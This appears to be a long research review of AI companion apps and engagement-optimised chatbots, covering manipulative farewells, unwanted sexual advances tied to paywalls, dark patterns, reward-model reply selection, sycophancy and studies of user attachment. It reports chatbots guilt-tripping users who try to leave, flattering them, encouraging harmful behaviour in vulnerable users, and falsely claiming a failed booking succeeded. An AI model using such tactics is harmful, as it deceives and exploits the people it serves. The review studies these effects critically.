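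The researchers also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi replied, in part, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Linky asked "Why would you do that?" and Replika asked what was making the user want to cancel. HiWaifu's character sent a slightly reproachful message and walked away, while Paradot produced a picture of the character with a blank face and no text. Replika's question could pass for ordinary customer service if it came from the company, but it is harder to dismiss when it comes from a friend the user is about to delete. These are single replies, so they provide little evidence of how often each app responds this way.

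This walk-through is more informative about design choices than the farewell audit. Of the 171 notes on anthropomorphic design, 84 concerned model-generated text or pictures, which may only reflect the model's training data. But 67 concerned the interface, which people designed (the other 20 could have been either). Staff at Replika chose to put the companion behind the payment screen, and staff at Paradot chose to charge for its memories, though outsiders can't know their reasons.

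Like the farewell audit, the walk-through covers only a new user's experience. The test account was also registered as a man looking for female characters, which may have affected how much erotica it received. Not all users object to human-like companions. Rauh and colleagues searched app-store reviews for comments on human-like behaviour and found somewhat more in favourable reviews than in critical ones, though there were only a handful per app.

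### Unsolicited sexual messages and the paywall

Replika users have reported an especially blunt sales tactic. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) started with 154,315 English-language Google Play reviews of Replika from September 2017 to October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 that a program classed as negative. GPT-3.5 then picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Human readers rejected 240 of these, leaving 800.

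In 177 of the 800 reviews, users described sexual advances that continued after they objected. Another 106 involved unwanted photos that the chatbot sent or requested. In 85, safeguards failed, and the advances continued after users told the chatbot to stop, voted down its messages, or set the relationship to "friend" or "brother". Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors.

In 93 reviews that Namvarpour and colleagues label a "seductive marketing scheme", users reported that the chatbot began a romantic or sexual exchange and the app then asked for a subscription to continue it. Several described a blurred but recognisably sexual picture, followed by an advertisement for the premium plan. One got the offer by the seventh message, with the explanation that the companion had missed them.

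Eight hundred complaints are about half a percent of the reviews the researchers collected, and complaints never exceeded 2.97% of a month's reviews. People who write reviews are not typical users, and each review is one person's account of a conversation nobody else saw. The count probably misses some complaints, though, because the researchers checked every review that GPT-3.5 had flagged but only a sample of 500 that it had not.

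The timing makes the complaints more credible. They surged around September 2022, when Replika's companions could first send selfies. The researchers' timeline shows a peak in December 2022, when male companions began sending erotic selfies. (Their text says December 2023, which must be an error because the data end two months earlier.) Complaints fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. Media coverage may also have affected what people wrote about.

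One reviewer suggested that the model picked up bad habits from its users. That could explain the flirting, but not the offer to sell blurred photographs, because the company would have had to build a system to blur and price them. The reviews don't show whether the company meant the offer to reach people who had asked only for a friend, or failed to prevent it.

### Screenshots and lists of dark patterns

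Users of the Reddit forum r/replika post their actual conversations with the chatbot, which store reviews only describe. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 35,390 excerpts that 10,149 users had posted there between 2017 and 2023, mostly as screenshots. They judged that 29.3% of the excerpts contained harmful behaviour by the chatbot.

That figure doesn't show how common harm is in ordinary chats, because people post what is funny, touching or shocking. GPT-4o also did most of the sorting. Humans who read a random sample of 2,000 found harm in 454 (22.7%), which suggests that GPT-4o labelled chats as harmful more readily than they did.

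Zhang and colleagues sorted the harmful cases into six groups. The largest was harassment and violence, at 34.3%. The others were breaches of the relationship (25.9%), false information (18.7%), verbal abuse and hate (9.4%), encouragement of drug use or self-harm (7.4%) and privacy violations (4.1%).

The researchers place emotional manipulation in the second group and distinguish it from control, which is open. In an example of control, a user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me!!" Manipulation is subtler. Another user had bought the companion an outfit but couldn't afford the necklace. Replika asked for the necklace, and the user promised to try to make it work. Other cases involved jealousy when users talked about the people in their lives.

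Control made up 6.2% of the harmful cases and manipulation 3.5%. Manipulation made up about 1% of the whole collection, far below the 31% that De Freitas and colleagues measured for Replika. The two results are compatible because the farewell audit examined the moment when a company has most reason to keep a user, while the Reddit collection covers whatever people chose to share, from older versions of the software. Users are also less likely to screenshot subtle influence than a threat or an insult, because they may not notice it.

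Surprisingly, users posted far more examples of companions being cold than being manipulative. Disregard, such as changing the subject when a parent says their daughter is being bullied, accounted for 13.2% of harmful cases. Bad software alone probably caused much of the trouble Replika users had in those years.

The researchers also classify the chatbot's role in each harm by who started it and how directly the chatbot took part. If the chatbot started it, it is a perpetrator when it does the harmful thing itself and an instigator when it nudges the user towards it. If the user started it, the chatbot is a facilitator when it joins in and an enabler when it merely approves or fails to object. These categories are useful for deciding what to fix. A company can teach an enabler to object, but a chatbot that begs for jewellery unprompted needs a different remedy.

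The broadest list so far comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, went through the existing research on dark patterns in websites, games and robots, and kept the 37 that could apply to chatbots. They arranged them in five groups:

- exploiting the user's data and the chatbot's memory of them
- misleading the user about what the chatbot is or can do
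- weakening the user's control over how long they stay
- simulating a social or emotional bond
- pressing the user to spend money

Some entries include examples from real products. Replika told visitors that "millions have already met their AI soulmates", while smaller text on the same page said only that 10 million people had joined. Kindroid, another companion app, created social media accounts for its companions and let paying users post on their behalf. In an example that independently supports the store reviews, a Replika user couldn't open a blurred "romantic selfie", and the chatbot replied, "Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together".

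The list also covers general-purpose chatbots, where some of the same tactics appear. Joshi and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT answer that ends by hinting at a further piece of information, much like the teaser. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a separate classification of dark patterns in language models, uses the term "interaction padding" for a related habit of giving long-winded replies and asking too many follow-up questions. In a general assistant, these tactics usually play on curiosity more than on affection.

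Auditors can use a list like this to decide what to look for, but not to judge how common a pattern is, and some of the 37 patterns are only possibilities. One of the most worrying possibilities is targeting users when they are vulnerable, for example by showing an advertisement to someone who has just confided that they feel desperate. Joshi and colleagues write that they have no evidence of companies doing this. The farewell audit was very unlikely to produce any, because every conversation began with a new user who had never told the app about any troubles.

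## Can training for engagement produce manipulation that nobody designed?

If a company's software keeps whichever replies hold users longest, it may end up using guilt trips that no employee wrote. Several companies have published how they trained chatbots to hold people's attention, so the mechanism is fairly easy to follow. It is much harder to tell whether this kind of training produced the farewells that auditors collected from companion apps.

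### Chat as a series of decisions

An early example is XiaoIce, a companion chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) treats a chat as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices in which each one affects what happens next. At every turn, the software uses the conversation so far to choose a reply or a "skill", such as recommending a song, and receives a reward that depends on how the user responds. The developers then look for the way of choosing that produces the most reward in the long run.

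Zhou and colleagues measured the reward in conversation turns per session, the average number of exchanges before a conversation ends. XiaoIce averaged 23, which they describe as more than in conversations with other chatbots and even between humans.

The developers knew that a chatbot could game this measure. For example, it could lengthen a session by repeating "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which usually gets an answer, until the user gave up. They therefore averaged the measure over millions of users and periods of one to six months, expecting annoying tricks to drive people away. This is a sensible safeguard against annoying tricks, but it wouldn't catch one that makes users feel needed.

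In one of the developers' sample conversations, XiaoIce recommends a good night's sleep and the user replies, "Okay, I am going to bed". XiaoIce answers that it is off to dream about its idol, a singer. The user asks about the singer and sends nine messages before the excerpt ends. During this exchange, XiaoIce shares a song and offers to send a reminder about concert tickets. XiaoIce didn't plead with the user to stay, and the user seems to have enjoyed the conversation, but it was a better result by the developers' measure than the user going to bed.

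### How Chai's system chose replies

The company behind the Chai app described a more direct method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). Its chatbot was GPT-J, an openly available language model, with extra training on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. The team left this model as it was and added a reward model, a second and much smaller model that scores possible replies. The system worked in four steps:

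1. The team collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, along with a record of what the user did next.
2. They labelled each reply. In the simplest version, a reply was "engaging" (y = 1) if the user sent another message and "not engaging" (y = 0) if the conversation ended there.
3. They trained the reward model to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it.
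4. When a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted N replies, usually four. The reward model scored them, and the user saw only the one with the highest score.

The score is a probability:

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, history)

Here r is the reply, and "history" is the earlier conversation. With the simplest label, R(r) is the estimated chance that the user will answer. Nobody had to decide what makes a reply engaging or ask users whether they had enjoyed the reply.

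This way of labelling counts an ordinary goodbye as a failure. Suppose a user says goodnight, the chatbot replies "Sleep well", and the user goes to sleep. "Sleep well" is labelled a failure because it was the last reply in the conversation, even though the user had already decided to leave.

### A worked example

Suppose a user types "I have to go" and the chatbot drafts the four replies below. All the numbers are invented.

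| Draft reply | Chance that the user answers | Chance that the user returns tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| "Goodnight! Sleep well." | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| "Good luck with the interview. Tell me how it goes!" | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| "Already? You only just got here." | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| "Wait, there's something I've been meaning to tell you." | 0.52 | 0.60 |

With the simplest label, the reward model's scores are the numbers in the middle column. The hook about something the companion has been meaning to say scores highest, at 0.52, so the app sends it. The kind goodbye scores lowest because it lets the user leave. If the app sent one of the four messages at random, the user would reply 29% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring message raises that to 52%, and the company's tests would show longer conversations.

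This can matter even if the chatbot rarely writes hooks. If 5% of its drafts are hooks and a hook always gets the top score, the chance that at least one of four drafts is a hook is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, so users would see hooks almost four times as often as the chatbot writes them. With 16 drafts, the chance is 56%. Irvine and colleagues found that using 16 drafts lengthened conversations by about 14% compared with four, but they kept to four because extra drafts cost money and slow the app down.

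A reward model that predicted whether the user would return tomorrow, the measure in the right-hand column, would instead rate the message about the interview highest. The same procedure can therefore favour a hook or a friendly goodbye, depending on what the company measures.

### What Chai's tests found

Chai ran live A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions of a product. Irvine and colleagues report in their summary that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. Each group in the retention tests had at least 10,000 new users. The 70% figure looks generous, because the largest increase in length in their detailed results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a better chatbot.

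The most informative test compared three reward models over 30 days. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing "retry" to get a different one, and the third whether both would happen. The table gives changes relative to users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
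|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether the user would continue gave the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The test doesn't show why. The replies may have used hooks that kept people talking but left them less keen to come back, or they may have been lively but slightly off the point. Either way, a company that cares about retention has a commercial reason not to reward continuation alone, although the best label for retention still included continuation.

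### What chatbots learned from real users

Irvine and colleagues measured how long people talked and whether they returned, but not what kinds of reply the system chose. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) applied nearly the same rule to BlenderBot, a public research chatbot from Meta, and did examine the replies. They trained scoring models on 3.1 million of BlenderBot's messages and used them to pick the highest-scoring of 20 drafts.

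When Pang and colleagues picked the BlenderBot replies that users were most likely to answer, the share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, and of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Human judges liked these replies no better than BlenderBot's ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that the chosen replies may have provoked people into responding one more time. When they instead picked replies likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words, controversial replies fell to 8.5%, and the judges preferred the chosen replies to the ordinary ones.

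This is the closest real test of the worked example. Nobody had asked the system to provoke people, but it did so because provocation got replies. The researchers didn't measure pleading or look at goodbyes, and they used a language model to classify what was controversial or unfriendly.

Another Meta experiment had the opposite effect on farewells. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the Meta AI assistant to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to messages. They used reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself to make high-scoring replies more likely. In live tests, giving Love reactions more weight in training produced 28% more of them than giving them none. It also made the chatbot say goodbye for no reason, including repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

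People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. "Bye" appeared in 0.72% of the chatbot's replies when training gave hearts no weight, 2.0% when it gave them a little, and 2.8% when it gave them more. The chatbot also asked only about half as many follow-up questions. Nobody at Meta wanted an assistant that ended conversations early, so this is strong evidence that training on users' reactions can produce a social habit the developers never planned, though this habit was the opposite of trying to keep users talking.

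*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account from a product with companion characters. It covers the characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's engineers developed 15 versions of the model with the stated goal of raising engagement. Seven of the eight versions they tested after the public launch raised it, and the largest rise in how much active users engaged was 19.4%.

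The engineers built a model much like Chai's, which predicted whether a user would continue within ten minutes. They decided it was too easy to game for direct use in reinforcement learning, so they used it only to help select training examples. Their main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies and picked the more engaging one.

Even so, active users engaged 2.9% less with version 12, although the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues responded by treating any such rate above 65% as a warning.

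That safeguard works when gaming the reward puts users off. A guilt trip that kept people talking would raise engagement, so it might never trigger the warning. The main qualities the engineers tracked in replies included length, emojis, preachiness and needless refusals, but not guilt or pressure to stay. Their safety checks were mainly for harmful content, so we can't tell from their results whether the characters became more manipulative.

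### Learning whom to manipulate

A system that serves millions of people could learn to manipulate only those who respond well to it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training and had it talk to users played by other language models, which gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. They then trained it towards the conversations users had liked, and repeated the cycle several times.

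In one setting, the user told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use and rewarded it for approving, so the chatbot learned to encourage the user. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through.

Because not every real user would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, the researchers reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding harmful replies. Those users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they were independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to behave properly with everyone else. This happened even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something in them distinguished the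 two groups.

The safeguards worked poorly:

- The researchers mixed in ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests.
- They had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.
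- They ran public tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as it had before training.

When the researchers had the therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, so reading the reasoning would have been a poor way to detect harmful replies.

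Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users to reward harm, so we can't tell from the experiment how many real people would. It also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than time spent. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much, so the results don't extend to a relationship that lasts for months.

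The 2% result still matters for companion apps, which store enough about their users to tell a lonely person from a busy one.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has had a milder version of this problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

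The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, so the company released it. *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about this period. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the newspaper found that managers overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone after tests showed that users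 kept coming back. The Decoder, citing the same investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success.

In Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's spokesperson gives a more innocent explanation. The spokesperson told the newspaper that the company looks at whether users come back because their return shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

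Thumbs up and down measure approval, so this wasn't strictly training for engagement. But the decision to release the model resembles Chai's method. Chai's software drafted several replies and kept the one users were most likely to answer. A company that tests several versions of a model and keeps the one users return to applies the same rule to whole models. This can produce a clingy or flattering chatbot even if nobody uses engagement as a training reward.

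### Evidence against the theory

People also talk longer to a better chatbot. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay to replies, conversations became 3% shorter. Pang and colleagues found that picking replies likely to get an answer of at least 20 words produced messages that human judges clearly preferred, though slightly more of them were unfriendly. While Nie and colleagues were working to raise engagement, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Much of the extra engagement in these studies probably came from better replies.

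The side effects also differ between models given the same training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts that would appeal to simulated readers. Both won more readers, but the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama.

Flattery can also come from earlier stages of training. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and usually only after that learns which answers people prefer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three open models, using three tests. Before any preference training, the models had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training increased sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons.

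Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models trained only to predict text rarely abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, while every model with further training sometimes did. The two teams' results are compatible if the example answers teach much of the habit. Neither team studied training on engagement, but their findings make it more plausible that some clingy goodbyes come from the text a model learned from, which for Chai's chatbot included novels.

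Chai, which published the method, had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five companion apps that had any. This is the strongest evidence against the theory, because Chai's rate should have been among the highest if choosing replies for engagement were the main cause. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the audit took place about two years after Chai published its method, and the company may have changed its system. The other four apps may also use engagement training without publishing it, and no one outside Chai knows what its rate would have been without a reward model.

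Training on users' reactions can produce social tactics that nobody designed, as Meta's goodbyes and BlenderBot's provocations show. No published experiment has shown that it produces guilt trips in a commercial companion app.

### Telling a learned tactic from a scripted one

A company or a character's author can script a tactic by putting it in the instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Someone with access to those instructions could test for this by deleting any line that tells the character to be clingy, then saying goodbye to it a few hundred more times. If the character stops pleading with the user to stay, the pleas were scripted, and if it continues, they came from the model's training or from the way the app selects replies.

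The next step would be to test whether engagement training was responsible. Han and colleagues compared versions that differed only in the weight of the heart signal, and "bye" became more common as the weight rose. The same pattern for "don't go" would be strong evidence of a learned tactic. Nie and colleagues already count stylistic habits, such as emojis or the phrase "I feel like", after each stage of training, so a company with a similar system could easily add a count of pleas to stay.

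Scripted habits can also spread through training. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that they couldn't affect its scores, but the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. The chatbot was copying earlier messages in the conversations it trained on. If an author made a popular character needy, its pleading could spread in the same way, even if the reward model didn't give pleas higher scores.

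Outsiders can't run most of these tests, which require a company's instructions and its earlier models. Chai is a partial exception, since Irvine and colleagues released their models and data. A researcher could give one of Chai's reward models the message "I have to go", followed by either a kind goodbye or a hook, and repeat this with many wordings. If the kind goodbyes usually scored higher, the worked example above would be wrong about Chai, at least for its 2023 system.

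## Do these tactics change what users do and how they feel?

De Freitas and colleagues also tested replies from their farewell audit on people, in three online experiments in May and June 2025 that measured what participants did in the next few minutes. Other teams have followed chatbot users for weeks or months to see how they feel, but have not tested manipulative farewells.

### What people did after saying goodbye

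In the first experiment, 1,161 people each chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion that De Freitas and colleagues had built on GPT-4 to talk like the popular apps. A pop-up then told them that their required time was over and asked them to send one of three goodbyes, such as "I'm going to head off now". One group got a warm farewell in return, while each of the other five got a different manipulative reply from the audit. Everyone then saw a prominent "End Conversation" button and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

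| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Warm farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Plea ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 0.93 | 42 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Teaser ("I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 |

All five manipulative replies raised engagement above the level seen after the warm farewell, by more than chance would explain. The teaser drew 3.37 extra messages and kept people for another 82 seconds. At least one of those messages comes with the design, because anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to write back. The paper's headline is that the manipulative replies raised engagement "by up to 14×", which is the teaser's 3.37 extra messages divided by the 0.23 messages that people sent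 after the warm farewell. The ratio is so high mainly because hardly anyone wrote anything after the warm farewell.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, 50 for each manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, including 54% of those who answered the plea. One of them told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". Others pushed back ("I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol"), and a third of those Jessie had grabbed by the arm reacted negatively.

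The plea drew less than one extra message per person on average. These messages were often polite refusals, but a company's dashboard would still record them as engagement. In the teaser's sample, by contrast, everyone who replied showed curiosity, usually by asking what Jessie wanted to say.

### Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment

Participants also rated how curious, angry and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The method multiplies how much the reply changed a feeling by how much more people wrote when they felt it more strongly, among those who got the same reply.

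The second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives the clearest figures because it compared only the teaser with an ordinary farewell. Among those who had chatted for 15 minutes, the teaser raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale. Each extra point of curiosity was associated with roughly 0.016 more messages, so the teaser's effect through curiosity was about 0.25 messages. Enjoyment was nearly the same after the teaser (57) and the ordinary farewell (58), so it can't explain the teaser's effect, even if people write more when they enjoy a chat.

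De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people stayed out of curiosity and not for pleasure. The evidence that they didn't stay for pleasure is strong, but the curiosity they reported explains only 0.25 messages. That is less than a tenth of the teaser's effect if it added as many messages here as in the first experiment. Politeness and whatever Jessie said next probably explain some of the rest. The link between curiosity and writing is also only a correlation, because the researchers couldn't assign people to be curious.

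In the first experiment, anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time. This is consistent with people typing a quick objection and leaving. Guilt did not help to explain any of the increases, although the plea seems designed to produce it. The researchers had doubted that guilt would matter, because people tend to feel it towards someone they are close to and these participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. We can therefore infer little from this result about someone who has talked to the same companion for two years.

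The second experiment also varied the length of the earlier chat. The teaser worked just as well after 5 minutes as after 15, so it works without much of a relationship. Both chats were short, though. The researchers also didn't repeat the test with the plea, which seems more likely to depend on closeness.

### What the tactics might cost a company

In the third experiment, which used a fictional app, participants rated their intention to quit at 70 out of 100 after the plea and 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm, compared with 46 after the flat reply and 43 after the teaser. They were also more inclined to say that the company deserved a lawsuit after the plea (31, against 17 for the flat reply), but not after the teaser.

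Participants were stating intentions about an imaginary product, and a score of 46 after "Okay. That's all for now" suggests that many never wanted to use it. But some reactions to the first experiment were spontaneous. One participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, where others who had taken part called the companion "clingy" and compared it to former partners.

The teaser therefore held people longest and did the fictional company no harm. A company that tested farewells this way would keep the teaser and drop the plea. Yet in the audit, hints at something worth staying for were only the fourth most common tactic, behind pleas and remarks about leaving too soon. This is some evidence that the companies had not used experiments to tune their apps' farewells, and that many of the pleas came from the models' training text or from the people who wrote the characters. It's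 also possible that attached users respond to pleas much more than strangers do, so pleas may work better in a real app than they did in this experiment.

### Paid strangers and scripted exits

The participants in the chat experiments said goodbye because a pop-up told them to. Many may not have wanted to leave, so the fact that they stayed after Jessie's reply could make the tactics look more powerful than they are. The payment probably had the opposite effect, because participants earned a fixed fee and didn't learn about the bonus for extra minutes until afterwards, so they had a reason to finish quickly and move on to other paid work.

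The bigger limitation is that each participant saw the tactic only once. A teaser may stop working after users learn that little follows it. A plea may work better as users grow attached, or it may drive them away. De Freitas and colleagues call for studies of repeated exposure in natural settings. No published trial has yet given one group an app that uses pleas and another group an app that doesn't, then followed both for months.

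### A month with a relationship-seeking AI

The closest study to such a trial varied the companion's overall manner instead of its farewells. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted how strongly Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, behaved as if it wanted a personal bond with the user.

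A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they could add to the activations at one of these layers:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers trained a vector on thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and personal and the other detached, until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the detached one more likely. The multiplier λ sets the strength and direction of the effect. At λ = 1, the AI joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and showed an interest in the relationship. At λ = −1, it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was the ordinary model. In the researchers' tests, a user could undo written instructions such as "be friendly" by asking the AI to act differently, but the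 vector's effect withstood such requests.

The vector also changed how much the AI flattered people. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Some of the effects below may therefore come from flattery rather than friendliness.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 finished. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomised whether the person discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

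The researchers were looking for a gap between liking and wanting. In addiction research, liking is the pleasure a person gets from something, and wanting is the drive to have more of it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler's urge to gamble, for example, can grow while the pleasure fades.

People's liking for the relationship-seeking versions did fade. On the first day, people rated them 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the others. People found both kinds equally helpful throughout.

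The researchers measured wanting through "separation distress", which is how sad people said they felt each week that the week's conversations were over. It was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It also rose over the month, and faster with those versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI for good, so it may partly reflect the end of the study rather than a steadily deepening attachment. Over the month, people came to feel less understood by the AI, especially with the warm versions.

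At the end, participants could finish immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI. About 44% chose to say goodbye, and they had reported far more separation distress than those who didn't (66 versus 36). This choice is better evidence than a rating because it took up people's own time. But taken together, the relationship-seeking versions got no more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye.

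People who had used a relationship-seeking version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They saw the AI as more of a friend, by 14 points, although on average people still thought of it as a tool.

The relationship-seeking versions lifted people's mood slightly after a conversation, but by the end of the month they had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who talked about emotional matters ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

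Kirk and colleagues also found that for 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while separation distress rose, a pattern they describe as a signal of dependency. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. "Dependency" is a strong word here, because the main classification used the direction of each change and not its size, so a slight drop in liking with a slight rise in separation distress was enough.

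Returning to a companion isn't proof of dependence either. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, among the trial's 183 participants, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika when researchers checked four weeks later.

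### Why the moderate dose had the largest effects

Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future were all highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1.

The researchers compare it to the uncanny valley, the theory that robots become unsettling when they look almost human. They think an AI that gushes or describes a childhood does more than people accept from a machine. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the AI's replies about as coherent at λ = 1 as at lower doses, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that a strong dose made it talk nonsense.

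The explanation is plausible and fits the farewell experiments, where a quiet teaser kept people in the conversation much longer than a declaration of need. But the trial didn't test it directly. The trial also tested only five doses, so the true peak could be some distance above or below 0.5. The participants were a cross-section of the British public, and someone who downloads an app to find a passionate virtual partner may well prefer a stronger dose.

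Kirk and colleagues rated 100 language models on the same scale and found that the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, with newer models tending to be more relationship-seeking. If a developer kept making a model warmer because users liked it, users would also become more attached to it, and they would start to object only after their attachment had peaked. Ratings from first conversations would encourage the developer to continue, because warm versions have their biggest advantage then.

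### Relief now, loneliness later?

The best-known evidence in favour of companions also comes from De Freitas. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, written with his two co-authors on the farewell study and the marketing researcher Stefano Puntoni, found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, an unhelpful chatbot had no effect, a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect, and a friendly, empathetic one had the largest. In another study, people who talked to the empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes every day for a week felt less lonely after using it.

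The published abstract calls these reductions in loneliness "momentary", which largely reconciles the results with less favourable ones, because a person can feel less lonely after each chat without being any less lonely at the end of the month.

For two weeks, psychologists at the University of British Columbia had 296 first-term students either text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write a one-sentence journal entry each day. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no more for loneliness than the journal, though it did seem to ease bad moods, and the researchers stress that they found no harm. Fisher notes in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that after the study, 33% of the students with a human partner kept in touch, while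 14% of the chatbot's users kept chatting with it.

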